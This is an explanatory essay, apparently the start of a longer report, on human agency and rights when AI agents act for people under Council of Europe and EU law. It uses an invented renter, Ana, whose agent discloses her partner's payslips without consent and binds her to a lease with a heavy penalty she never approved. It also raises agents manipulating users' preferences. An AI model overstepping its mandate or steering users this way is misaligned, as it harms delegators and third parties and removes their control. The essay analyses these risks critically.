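# Human agency and rights when AI agents act on people's behalf: the Council of Europe and EU approaches

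## Agents that act for people, and the two European legal systems

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses tools to carry out a task. People and organisations use agents to answer mail, fill in applications, buy goods and accept contracts. These acts affect others and often have legal effects. The person who delegates an act may keep more or less control over it, and the people it affects may have had no part in the decision to delegate. In Europe, the legal system of the Council of Europe, which is based on human rights treaties, and that of the European Union (EU) apply to these matters alongside national law. Both rely heavily on consent, human review and the ability to contest a decision.

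### What an agent does

A search engine returns links and a chatbot returns text, which have no further effect until a person acts on them. An agent sends the message or makes the payment itself. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a study of the duties of firms that offer agents, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) treat this use of external tools (mail, databases, browsers, payment systems) as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. They describe four further characteristics. An agent breaks a general goal into smaller tasks and puts them in order. It takes intermediate steps without human approval for each one. It changes things outside itself, e.g. by writing files or carrying out transactions. It also checks the results against the goal and adjusts its plan, for example by trying again or taking a different approach.

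How much an agent does alone varies by product and often by the user's settings. Some agents show an approval prompt, a request for the user's permission, before every action. Others complete the whole task and report at the end. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers the entire range because its Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". "Independence" is the safer word for a machine's freedom to act without instruction, because autonomy in the older sense belongs to people, who can govern themselves by reasons and values they endorse.

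According to Nannini and colleagues, organisations were deploying agents at scale by April 2026. Customer-service agents look up a buyer's order history and process refunds. Recruitment agents screen CVs, rank candidates, book interviews and draft rejections. Accounts agents extract figures from invoices, match them to purchase orders and trigger payment. In these examples the agent works for the organisation, and private individuals deal with it as customers or applicants. A person can also use their own agent in these transactions, and it may well have to deal with the organisation's agent.

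### Ana's flat

Ana, an invented person, lives in an EU member state and is looking for somewhere to rent in December 2026. She gives an agent access to her mail, her identity papers and a payment account capped at 1,500 euros, and asks it to find and secure a flat. She gives no other instructions.

The agent searches the listings and starts applying for Ana. It includes her partner's payslips, which it found in her mail, in one application, although nobody has asked the partner. One landlord's scoring system rejects Ana. The agent accepts a lease from another landlord, with a heavy penalty for leaving early, and pays a deposit of 1,200 euros.

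The payment stayed within the cap, which was the only limit Ana set. But the cap limits only the money that can leave the account, not what she can owe under the lease. The lease is her largest exposure because it commits her to months of rent and, if she moves out early, to the penalty.

Ana is the delegator, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The agent's mandate is what she has authorised it to do, including the limits on that authority. The two landlords are counterparties, the people the agent deals with for her. Her partner is a third party, someone who is affected by the agent's act but is not on either side of the deal. Anyone else whose letters are in Ana's mailbox is also a third party if the agent reads those letters.

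The AI Act adds two roles. A provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market. A deployer uses one under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The firm that offers Ana her agent is a provider. If it built the agent on another company's model, that company has separate duties as the model's provider, and the law then has two objects to regulate, as Nannini and colleagues put it. The landlord with the scoring system is a deployer, at least if letting flats is the landlord's business, and whoever sold the system is its provider.

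Ana is not a deployer, because she is looking for a home, not running a business. Few people would want a tenant to carry a company's compliance duties, but this means that the Act's duties for deployers may apply to no one on her side of the transaction. A firm that runs the agent for her on its own servers is arguably both provider and deployer. Nannini and colleagues accept that a single firm can hold both roles, but it is debatable whether a consumer service of this kind meets the definition of a deployer.

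### Strasbourg and Luxembourg

The Council of Europe, based in Strasbourg, has 46 member states, including all 27 EU members and others such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. It works mainly through treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR). The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints from individuals who say a state has violated the Convention, but they must first have tried the national courts. Ana could not sue her landlord there, because complaints must be against a state. She could at most argue that her own country had failed to protect her rights against what the landlord did.

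EU law applies to private parties more directly. An EU regulation takes effect in every member state without a national law to implement it, and it can impose duties on a software company or a landlord. Ana would rely on it before an ordinary national court. If the regulation's meaning is in doubt, that court can refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, and a court of last instance generally must. The national court then decides the case in light of the answer.

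The Council of the European Union, usually called "the Council", is separate from the Council of Europe, despite the similar names. It consists of ministers of the 27 EU states and passes EU laws together with the European Parliament. The two legal systems do overlap. Every EU state is a party to the ECHR, although the EU itself is not. Where a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights corresponds to one in the ECHR, the Charter gives it the same meaning and scope as a minimum.

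EU law is more directly useful to Ana in a dispute with a landlord or with the provider of an agent. The ECHR sets the standard for the state's conduct, including how well its laws and courts protect her.

### Six instruments and their status

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it protects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Convention on Human Rights (1950) | The 46 Council of Europe states | Civil and political rights, e.g. private life and a fair hearing | In force since 1953 |
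| Convention 108 (1981) and its modernised form, Convention 108+ (2018) | States that ratify, some of them outside Europe | People whose personal data others process | Convention 108 in force since 1985; 108+ not in force, with 34 of the 38 ratifications it needs |
| Framework Convention on AI (2024) | States that ratify, and the EU | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law wherever AI systems affect them | Not in force; 21 signatories, one ratification |
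| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (2000) | EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law | Fundamental rights, with a separate right to data protection | Legally binding since 2009 |
| General Data Protection Regulation, GDPR (2016) | Controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and those who process data for them; not people in purely personal or household activity | Personal data, and other rights that their misuse would harm | Applies since 2018; in June 2026 a proposal to amend it had not reached final negotiations |
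| AI Act (2024) | Providers, deployers and certain others, such as importers | Health, safety and fundamental rights | In force since August 2024; applies in stages until August 2028 |

The Council of Europe (2026) counted Albania as the 21st signatory of the Framework Convention on 15 June 2026, after the United States, Japan and Canada, among others. Signing alone does not make a country a party, and the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database showed only one ratification in late October 2026, by the EU on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of more than three months, so it cannot take effect before 2027. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the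 three. None of the 27 EU countries has signed in its own name, so the three would currently have to come from other member states, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

Even if it were in force, the Framework Convention would give Ana less additional protection than its subject suggests. Its core obligations concern public authorities and private bodies that act for them. Each party must also address the risks from other private actors, but may choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these actors. When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it would do so through the AI Act, and that other EU law might contribute. In practice, the treaty will therefore protect people dealing with landlords and agent providers in the EU about as well as the AI Act does, and any gap in the Act will remain unless other EU law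 fills it.

Convention 108+ is closer to the number of ratifications it needs. *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (Council of Europe, 2026) reported Moldova's ratification on 15 May 2026 and gave 38 as the minimum for entry into force. No other state had ratified by late November, according to the Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*. The database lists Belgium, Czechia, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden as signatories that have yet to ratify, so the four missing ratifications could all come from within the EU. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Norway have declared that they apply the new text provisionally. The delay makes little difference to Ana, because the GDPR already covers her, but it matters more to people in states where the GDPR does not apply.

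### The two omnibus laws

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a two-part package to amend several EU digital laws at once. One proposal concerned the AI Act, and the other the GDPR and other data rules. By June 2026 the two proposals had "diverged sharply", according to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market.

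Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal on the AI proposal on 7 May 2026. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. Its main effect is delay. The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and keeps its heaviest duties for those it classes as high-risk, either because of their use (the uses stand in a list, Annex III) or because they belong to regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators justified the postponement by the late arrival of technical standards and of national supervisory structures. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates as they now stand:

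- 2 February 2025: the first prohibitions, among them harmful manipulation by AI.
- 2 August 2025: duties for providers of general-purpose AI models.
- 2 August 2026: transparency rules and the start of enforcement for the parts already applicable.
- 2 December 2026: a new ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material. Certain providers of older systems that generate synthetic content must also meet one of the transparency rules by this date.
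- 2 December 2027: duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which the original Act would have applied from August 2026.
- 2 August 2028: duties for high-risk AI in regulated products.

These dates matter in Ana's case. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use. A landlord's system for scoring tenants is different, but one that estimates whether an applicant can pay is similar. Even if the landlord's system counts as high-risk, the corresponding duties do not yet apply in December 2026, so neither the landlord nor the system's provider has to meet them when the system turns Ana down.

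Some high-risk systems may not have to meet the duties even in 2028. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that was on the market before the duties begin falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The original Act contained a similar exemption with an earlier cut-off. Moving the start date therefore allows more systems to stay outside the rules for as long as their design doesn't change significantly.

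Annex III does not list searching for a flat, so the provider of Ana's own agent appears to face the transparency rules and the prohibitions but not the high-risk duties. This would be true even if the provider were established outside the EU, because Article 2 covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article as amended.

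The proposal to amend the GDPR has moved more slowly, and critics have objected to it for opposite reasons. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a statement by a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed a first Council compromise in March that dropped several of the proposed changes, but still called for the whole package to be rejected. Truth on the Market complained that the reform of cookie consent did not go far enough. In June, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, a blog post by a company that sells consent software, a further compromise removed the new articles on cookie consent and on "legitimate interests" in AI, a legal ground that lets a firm process data without asking for consent. The Council had not yet voted on its negotiating position, and the Parliament was waiting for an impact study due in October. A law firm's note published by EACCNY, a transatlantic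 chamber of commerce, said the Council hoped to adopt all its omnibus laws before the end of 2026, an ambitious timetable given that talks between the institutions on the GDPR proposal had not begun by the summer. Until the legislators adopt a text, the existing GDPR applies to Ana's mail and her partner's payslips.

### Laws written for other cases

None of the six instruments was written mainly with personal agents in mind. The ECHR, Convention 108 (including its 2018 revision), the Charter and the GDPR all predate language models that could search for a flat on someone's behalf. The Framework Convention starts from the use of AI by public authorities. The AI Act, the most detailed of the six on AI, contains no legal definition of an agent. Nannini and colleagues regard this as deliberate, since the legislators wanted a definition of AI systems that would survive changes in technology.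 By 2026 agents were in wide use, and the legislators included them in the omnibus regulation. Its new Annex XIV puts "Agentic AI" under a residual code for emerging technologies, in a list that determines which inspection bodies may assess which kinds of system. The entry creates no duties for providers of agents and no rights for the people who use them.

Nannini and colleagues show that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, even though the Act does not use the word "agent". They hold that the existing framework addresses the risks of agents in principle, but they see difficulty in applying it. As of early 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, had issued no guidance specifically on agents, and the Commission's help desk described its thinking on them as "only preliminary". In the absence of guidance, Nannini and colleagues advise providers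 to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's actions in the outside world, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The inventory for Ana's agent would have to include her partner, who has never used the agent.

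## What human agency means when someone else does the acting

Ana took part in the search for her flat, although she wrote no application and accepted no lease herself. She wanted a home and gave an agent the means to find one. Human agency is a person's capacity to form their own aims and to shape their life by acting on them, directly or through others. Whether acting through others counts is contested. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as the capacity to shape one's future wilfully by taking action in one's environment, which leaves open whether a delegate's act belongs to the person who wanted it done.

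### What agency is not

Autonomy requires more than agency. A gambler who plans his week around the casino and borrows the money to play exercises agency. He is autonomous only if he governs himself by reasons and values he can endorse, and he may well despise the habit. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study of how a chatbot can weaken people's control over their own lives, makes a similar distinction, since someone can act effectively on values they acquired through coercion or manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes this personal autonomy from moral autonomy, the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself.

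Control is the power to steer a process and correct it while it runs. A taxi passenger has agency but little control, because she chooses the destination and someone else drives. According to *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a study of whether users can revise a direction they gave an assistant earlier, making the final choice to use an AI system's output does not by itself give a person control over the resulting action. If Ana's agent had shown her one finished lease to accept or reject, she would have had no influence on how it narrowed several hundred listings to that one.

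Freedom of choice concerns the options open to a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that people who govern themselves are not guaranteed more options. Ana may choose a flat with full autonomy even if she can afford only two. Welfare, by contrast, concerns how well a person's life goes. If a parent or a machine picked Ana a better flat than any she would have found, she would be better off without having exercised her agency.

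People's feeling of controlling their actions and the consequences, which psychologists call the "sense of agency", can also differ from their capacity to act. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this sense from a broader feeling of being capable, and both from what people can actually do. Ana might feel powerful when the agent reports success, then find out about the penalty clause a month later.

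Engineers also use "agency" and "autonomy" to describe machines. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) defines a system's "agency" as what it can perceive and affect, and its "autonomy" as how far it operates without human involvement. A designer can increase both in a system while leaving its user with less agency or autonomy in the human sense.

### Endorsement, history and relationships

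The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to act on that craving. If he takes the drug, he acts on a desire that he does not want to be his will. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), described autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order wishes and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values.

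Both accounts readily allow delegation, since neither requires Ana to carry out the task herself. She needs to endorse the wish that sets the agent going, and arguably the arrangement itself. Suppose she wants the search over quickly but, on reflection, would rather be someone who takes care over where she lives. On Frankfurt's view, the delegation would be flawed even if the flat turned out well.

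The standard objection is that this leads to a regress. If a second-order desire makes the first one Ana's own, something must make the second one hers, and a third-order desire would raise the same question. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) sorts the replies into structural accounts, such as those of Frankfurt and Michael Bratman, and procedural ones, such as those of Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele. Roughly, structural theorists look at how a person's attitudes fit together when they act, and procedural theorists look at how the person came to have them. Frankfurt changed his answer several times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* records that he appealed first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to "satisfaction" with one's motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance.

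Satisfaction seems too easy to produce. An agent could gradually shift Ana's taste in flats towards the listings that pay its provider a commission, and she might feel no restlessness about it. She would then pass Frankfurt's later test, but a procedural theorist would ask where the taste came from. Bratman's emphasis on policies, described in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, fits delegation better because a mandate is a kind of policy. Ana can endorse a rule, for example that the agent must never accept a penalty clause without asking her. Her endorsement then covers the steps that follow the rule, which she could not endorse individually because there are several hundred.

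*Autonomy, ethical* (Reath, 1998) contrasts a permissive approach to autonomy, which accepts any values that people adopt on their own, with a stricter one, which requires a capacity to revise one's values in the light of objective or fully reasonable ones. Someone with a settled wish never to decide anything can delegate every decision and remain autonomous on the permissive approach, but perhaps not on the stricter one.

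Relational accounts of autonomy hold that people develop and exercise autonomy within social relationships, so family, gender, class and power can support or prevent it. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought several of these accounts together in *Relational Autonomy* (2000), and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers them alongside feminist criticisms of autonomy. Some relational philosophers treat relationships as causes of autonomy, while others hold that certain social conditions are part of what autonomy is.

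If relational theories are right, dependence on an agent is not a defect in itself, because everyone depends on others. It matters more who controls the agent, whether Ana could move to a different one, and whether landlords still read applications that a person typed. Two tenants with the same wishes and settings might differ in autonomy because only one has another way to find housing. Endorsement theories tend not to capture this difference because they mainly concern the tenant's own attitudes. Relational theories, by contrast, can make a person's autonomy depend on so many social facts that it is hard to say whether a given act of delegation respected it.

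### What the official texts mean by it

Article 7 of the Framework Convention requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy in activities within the lifecycle of AI systems. The word "agency" appears only in the explanatory report, which does not bind the parties. Its drafters warn against AI activities that dehumanise people, undermine their agency or reduce them to data points. They describe autonomy as a capacity for self-determination, which includes making choices without coercion, and add that people must have control over the use and impact of AI in their lives.

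That last demand is far-reaching. Ana controls the use of her own agent, at least in principle, but not the scoring system that turned her down, and her partner controls neither. However, the obligation falls on states, and the treaty is not yet in force. The ECHR already applies. According to the Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and AI*, ECHR standards also cover areas the Framework Convention leaves out and member states that have not joined it, and the Strasbourg court treats personal autonomy as an important principle behind the right to private life.

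In the EU, the phrase "human agency and oversight" goes back to April 2019, when an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI and made it the first of seven requirements. The group wanted users to have enough knowledge and suitable tools to understand AI systems, make informed autonomous decisions about them and, where possible, challenge them. It warned of systems that influence behaviour through subconscious processes, and it emphasised the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It also described how people can oversee a system by intervening in each decision, monitoring it in operation, or deciding whether and how to use it. The guidelines are voluntary, though a recital of the AI Act refers to them.

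The group wrote mainly for a person deciding how to respond to a system in front of them. But a user who understands an agent well may still know very little about the deal it is making. Checklists can repeat the group's emphasis. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, turns a requirement called "human autonomy and agency" into measures such as logging interactions where manipulation may arise, encouraging users to choose among relevant alternatives and reminding them at intervals that they are dealing with an AI system. These three measures would not necessarily stop Ana's agent from accepting the lease.

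The most recent official text is the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors and its ethics group. The two groups argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice. They would let lower-risk applications move faster and require stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. The abstract does not define human agency, but ends by listing it with security, fundamental rights and democratic accountability as something governance must always safeguard.

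Eleven days later, the American nonprofit DG Humana objected that such a promise can leave unclear whose agency it protects. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), its response to the abstract and the Commission's news page, describes a hypothetical housing office clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants. She may move any name, but she has forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds each. She cannot see what the ranking left out, and applicants cannot tell her anything in a form the list can record.

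The objection is sound but limited. A rule that strengthens the clerk's powers may do nothing for the applicant, and Ana's case has the same structure, except that it also involves her partner, whom neither side consulted. A legislator who uses the word therefore has to say which person must be able to do what, but the objection does not show that the two advisory groups chose the wrong word.

### The case that delegation extends agency

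People have always acted through others, and an argument for AI agents builds on that:

1. A person who acts through a delegate exercises their own agency.
2. An AI agent can be a delegate in this sense.
3. With an AI agent, people can carry out more of their aims than they could alone.
4. Handing tasks to AI agents therefore extends human agency.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) defend a similar view in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, where they argue that websites should not block agents that users have authorised. They write that a delegate needs no new entitlement of its own, because the principal uses it to exercise an entitlement they already hold. On this view, Ana's agent may read a listing for her if she may read it herself.

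This supports the premise about delegates only in part, because an agent can use a person's entitlements without pursuing her aims. Ana is entitled to accept a lease with a heavy penalty, and an agent that accepts it uses that entitlement, but it may not be carrying out any aim of hers. Human delegates have raised the same problem for centuries. An heir who never tells his estate managers what he wants and never looks at the books exercises very little agency through them. The premise holds only when the delegate's acts follow from the person's aims.

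*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) raises a more specific objection to comparing human and artificial delegates. It argues that human delegation works through a shared understanding that the parties can check. A subordinate learns the organisation's purposes through training and daily contact, and a manager can ask whether they see why something matters and correct them in conversation. An AI agent has no comparable professional upbringing, and a conversation is not guaranteed to change its underlying dispositions.

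Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's mail, dozens of items an hour. If she reviews every item, she might as well answer the mail herself. If she reviews only overall patterns, she will miss breaches of confidence that matter to her. Baum and colleagues argue that she can still delegate, but should set out her rules, values and conditions for referral before the agent starts, then inspect what it did and revise them. Their objection therefore leaves the premise intact, provided the delegator makes explicit much of what a good secretary would have picked up.

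Pattison and colleagues expect agents to help ordinary users carry out more of their aims by giving them the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. An agent could compare prices, challenge unfair charges and handle complicated paperwork. This gain is plausible, but part of it may disappear when many people use agents. If every applicant for a flat has an agent that replies within seconds, none of them gains an advantage from speed. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from agents in everyday life and at work, also found that participants valued taking part in some activities for their own sake. Someone who enjoys looking at flats, for example, does not gain from having an agent complete more searches. Participants also distinguished between letting an agent carry out a task and giving it the authority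 to decide.

### The case that it wears agency away

The opposing argument concerns what happens to the person over months and years:

1. People lose the skills they leave to an agent, and they need those skills to act on their aims.
2. An agent shapes the preferences of the person it serves.
3. People exercise no agency over choices they have stopped noticing.
4. Continued delegation therefore wears human agency away.

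Sharma and colleagues dispute the first premise. In their example, a sailor who gains satellite navigation and loses the ability to steer by the stars has lost a skill but no power over his life. They argue that losing a skill disempowers someone only if it was integral to seeing the world accurately, judging what matters or acting on their values. This seems right, and it narrows the premise considerably. Ana can forget how to fill in a landlord's form without being disempowered. But if she can no longer read a contract and notice what it commits her to, she cannot judge whether the agent has served her.

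The claim about preferences also applies to most advisers. Friends, estate agents and newspapers influence what people want in a home, and hardly anyone thinks this alone destroys agency. Defenders of the premise therefore need a line between influence and manipulation, which *When History Overrides Intent* treats as necessary for sound design. An AI agent does have unusual opportunities to influence its user, because it chooses what they see, may know what is in their mail, and can repeat a small push at every step. On a procedural account of autonomy, the test would be whether Ana would still accept the preference if she knew how she had acquired it.

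According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), agents that do more on their own involve users less often, so users can observe, approve or reverse fewer of the agents' choices. Earlier research on rare human intervention concerned trained operators of machines with fixed functions, but agents take open-ended tasks from untrained people in ordinary language.

The premise is too broad, though it does apply to the choice that cost Ana most. People walk to work out of habit, without choosing each turn, and lose nothing by it. A choice they don't notice can still be theirs if it falls under a policy they adopted and they would notice it going wrong. Someone walking to work would notice a closed road at once, but Ana did not notice the penalty, and her instructions did not cover it.

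The two arguments are compatible because the first is strongest on what a person can get done in the short term, and the second on what they will want and be able to judge in a few years. Both depend on how the person delegates, so neither supports a general conclusion about delegation.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent always picks what its user would have picked, and it finds Ana the flat she would have chosen without asking her a single question. By the first argument, this is delegation at its best, and Ana is no worse off. But people often find out what they want by looking. Had she visited five flats, she might have discovered that she cares more about light than about distance from work. The agent satisfies her existing wishes but takes away a chance to form new ones. Losing that chance matters little when she is buying printer paper, but rather more when she is choosing a home.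 Ana also cannot tell whether the agent is guessing perfectly or is merely confident unless she sometimes checks.

Respecting a person's agency does not always mean obeying their latest instruction. Suppose Ana tells her agent not to raise her rent limit, even if she later begs it to. Dworkin discusses the classical version, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast and disobey his later orders, so that he can hear the Sirens and survive. Odysseus exercises his autonomy by limiting his own freedom.

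Odysseus foresaw a particular temptation, the restriction ended when the ship had passed, and his crew could see the rocks. But Ana might change her mind for a good reason, such as a job offer in a more expensive city, and an agent that treats every change of mind as weakness would hold her to a decision she made last month, when she knew less. Such a restriction is compatible with her agency if it is narrow and ends on a date she set, or if someone can lift it when circumstances change.

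The argument from lost skill seems strongest for a person who can no longer do the task unaided, but much depends on the person's history and on what they can still do. A tenant who is losing his sight may need the agent to search for a flat on his own terms. This help does not reduce his agency because, as relational accounts explain, everyone manages partly through support from others. Someone who let a skill lapse out of convenience is in a weaker position, but not because they need help. The danger is depending on one particular agent, whose provider can raise the price, change the terms or close the service. Both people are safer if they can judge the result and get the same help elsewhere.

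### Handing over a task and handing over the power to govern

A public dispute in November 2026 involved a related distinction, between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios reported on the 25th, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Dario Amodei drew this distinction and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours giving up human free will. Axios stood by its report.

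Driving involves many decisions, some of them about life and death, yet few people would say that a car passenger has given up self-government. The passenger chooses the destination, can get out and, as a citizen, has a say in the traffic rules. People who hand over the power to govern give up making the rules, and possibly the means of taking that power back. A society that had left its legislation and courts to AI systems might have no one who could dismiss them in the way Ana can dismiss her agent.

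The line is less firm than the example suggests, because many delegated tasks can have a combined effect. If most tenants and landlords in a city let agents negotiate, the usual lease terms there will be whatever the agents tend to accept, and nobody will have decided on them. Sharma and colleagues connect their work on individuals to a scenario of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy and culture as AI takes over their roles in both. This could happen without anyone knowingly giving up power. They regard the loss as more permanent and pervasive than anything that happens to one person in one conversation.

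### Attempts to measure it

HumanAgencyBench tests how AI models answer, not what happens to the people who use them. Sturgeon and colleagues chose six behaviours they thought supported agency. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 after automatic checks for quality and variety. They sent these to 25 models. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer out of ten, deducting points for listed faults.

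| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a dense paragraph with one false claim in it | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
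| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance towards an answer, without the answer itself | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Scores varied widely around the averages. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but came last on avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1%. On keeping social boundaries, one Claude 3.5 model scored 93.5% and the later Claude 4 Sonnet 12.7%, so newer models are not reliably better. Ana would be most interested in whether an agent asks questions when its instructions are incomplete. Twelve of the older models scored under 10% on this, while four of the newest scored between 62% and 81%. If agents improved similarly, hers would be more likely to ask about penalty clauses.

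To check o3's marking, 468 people assessed 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, o3 reached 0.58 with the average human score, while individual raters reached only 0.32 with the average of the others. The model was a fair substitute for the raters, who disagreed a good deal about what supports agency. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a target. The tests consist of single English messages, and a model that always guessed correctly what the user meant would score badly for asking clarifying questions. So would a model suited to experienced users who prefer a quick answer.

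In a study of real conversations, Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. A footnote extends the last criterion to actions taken on the person's behalf, so the definition is directly relevant to AI agents. Someone who lets an AI draft a public comment on a planning project, and submits one that misstates their position, is disempowered under this definition even though they could have written the comment themselves. Because the definition concerns outcomes, it leaves out part of the concern about lost skill.

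The team applied it to 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant exchanges and a stronger one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe, without anyone reading the users' raw data. Since a transcript rarely shows what a person values, the ratings mostly measure potential rather than actual disempowerment. Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for those about software development.

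Roughly 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) showed clear signs that the user had acted against their own values. Many of these users had sent a partner or relative messages written by the AI, and regretted it. The true figure is probably higher, because people who regret something may not return to tell the chatbot. But Anthropic's own model rated the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of the human rating in over 95% of checked cases, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

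A separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations raises doubts about user satisfaction as a measure. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, but much less often than average when the transcript showed that they had acted against their own values. People seem to like having decisions made for them until they see the result. The sample includes only users who chose to leave a rating, so it may not represent other users.

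Newer research includes users' own views. Beacock and colleagues, most of them at Google or the research firm Gemic, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Participants often said that AI had made them more capable, and they kept using it after serious failures. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation, learned ten hours before the meeting that it had not produced one, and still continued to use it. Several participants feared losing mental sharpness. Participants reported fewer gains in dealing with institutions than in getting tasks done or thinking clearly. People with unstable lives reported the largest gains and used AI with the fewest limits. Because the researchers recruited people who already used chatbots every day, the study cannot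 show how common such gains are or whether they are real.

None of these studies compared what people could do before and after they started to delegate. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes measures for this, including whether an agent's help changes a user's future ability to understand, decide and recover from mistakes. It recommends a baseline and several separate scores rather than a single total. Without such data, the claim that delegation reduces agency over the years rests mostly on argument and users' fears.

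### Conditions on which most accounts agree

Under most of the accounts, a delegated act would remain an exercise of the delegator's agency only if it met a few conditions, one of which is that the delegator understands what she has delegated. Ana need not follow each step, but she must know what kinds of act she has made possible and roughly what she could lose as a result. She understood that the agent could spend 1,500 euros but may not have realised that it could bind her to a lease.

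Ana must also endorse the aim and the limits after a real opportunity to think about them. A hurried click is weak evidence that she has done so, and so is a good mood afterwards. Theorists disagree about what counts as endorsement, but hardly any would count Ana's silence about penalty clauses. Baum and colleagues advise setting the rules beforehand and inspecting the results afterwards, which gives her two opportunities to endorse or object.

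Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever authorised it. Ana can delete a draft application that an agent has saved, but a payment or a final submission is hard to undo. She could withdraw the agent's mandate at any time, but this would not help her once the agent had accepted the lease. For such actions, the power to revoke protects her only if the agent pauses before it commits her.

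Finally, Ana must be able to take the task back, either to do it herself or to give it to someone else. The second option matters for people who could never have done the task alone. Many relational theorists would also ask whether Ana could have refused to use an agent and still found a flat.

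## Which rights are at stake, and whose

The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) contains no right to human agency, but it protects some of what people need to exercise agency, such as privacy, freedom of thought and access to a court. These protections apply to everyone, including people who never chose to use an AI agent. One act by an agent can therefore affect several people's rights. When Ana's agent applied for a flat using her partner's payslips, it acted on her wish for a home but also disclosed her partner's income.

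The rights at stake concern how others treat Ana and the people around her during the search. Neither Ana nor any other applicant has a Convention right to the flat itself. In Chapman v United Kingdom (2001), the Strasbourg court held that Article 8 protects a person's home but does not entitle anyone to be given one.

### Ana's own rights

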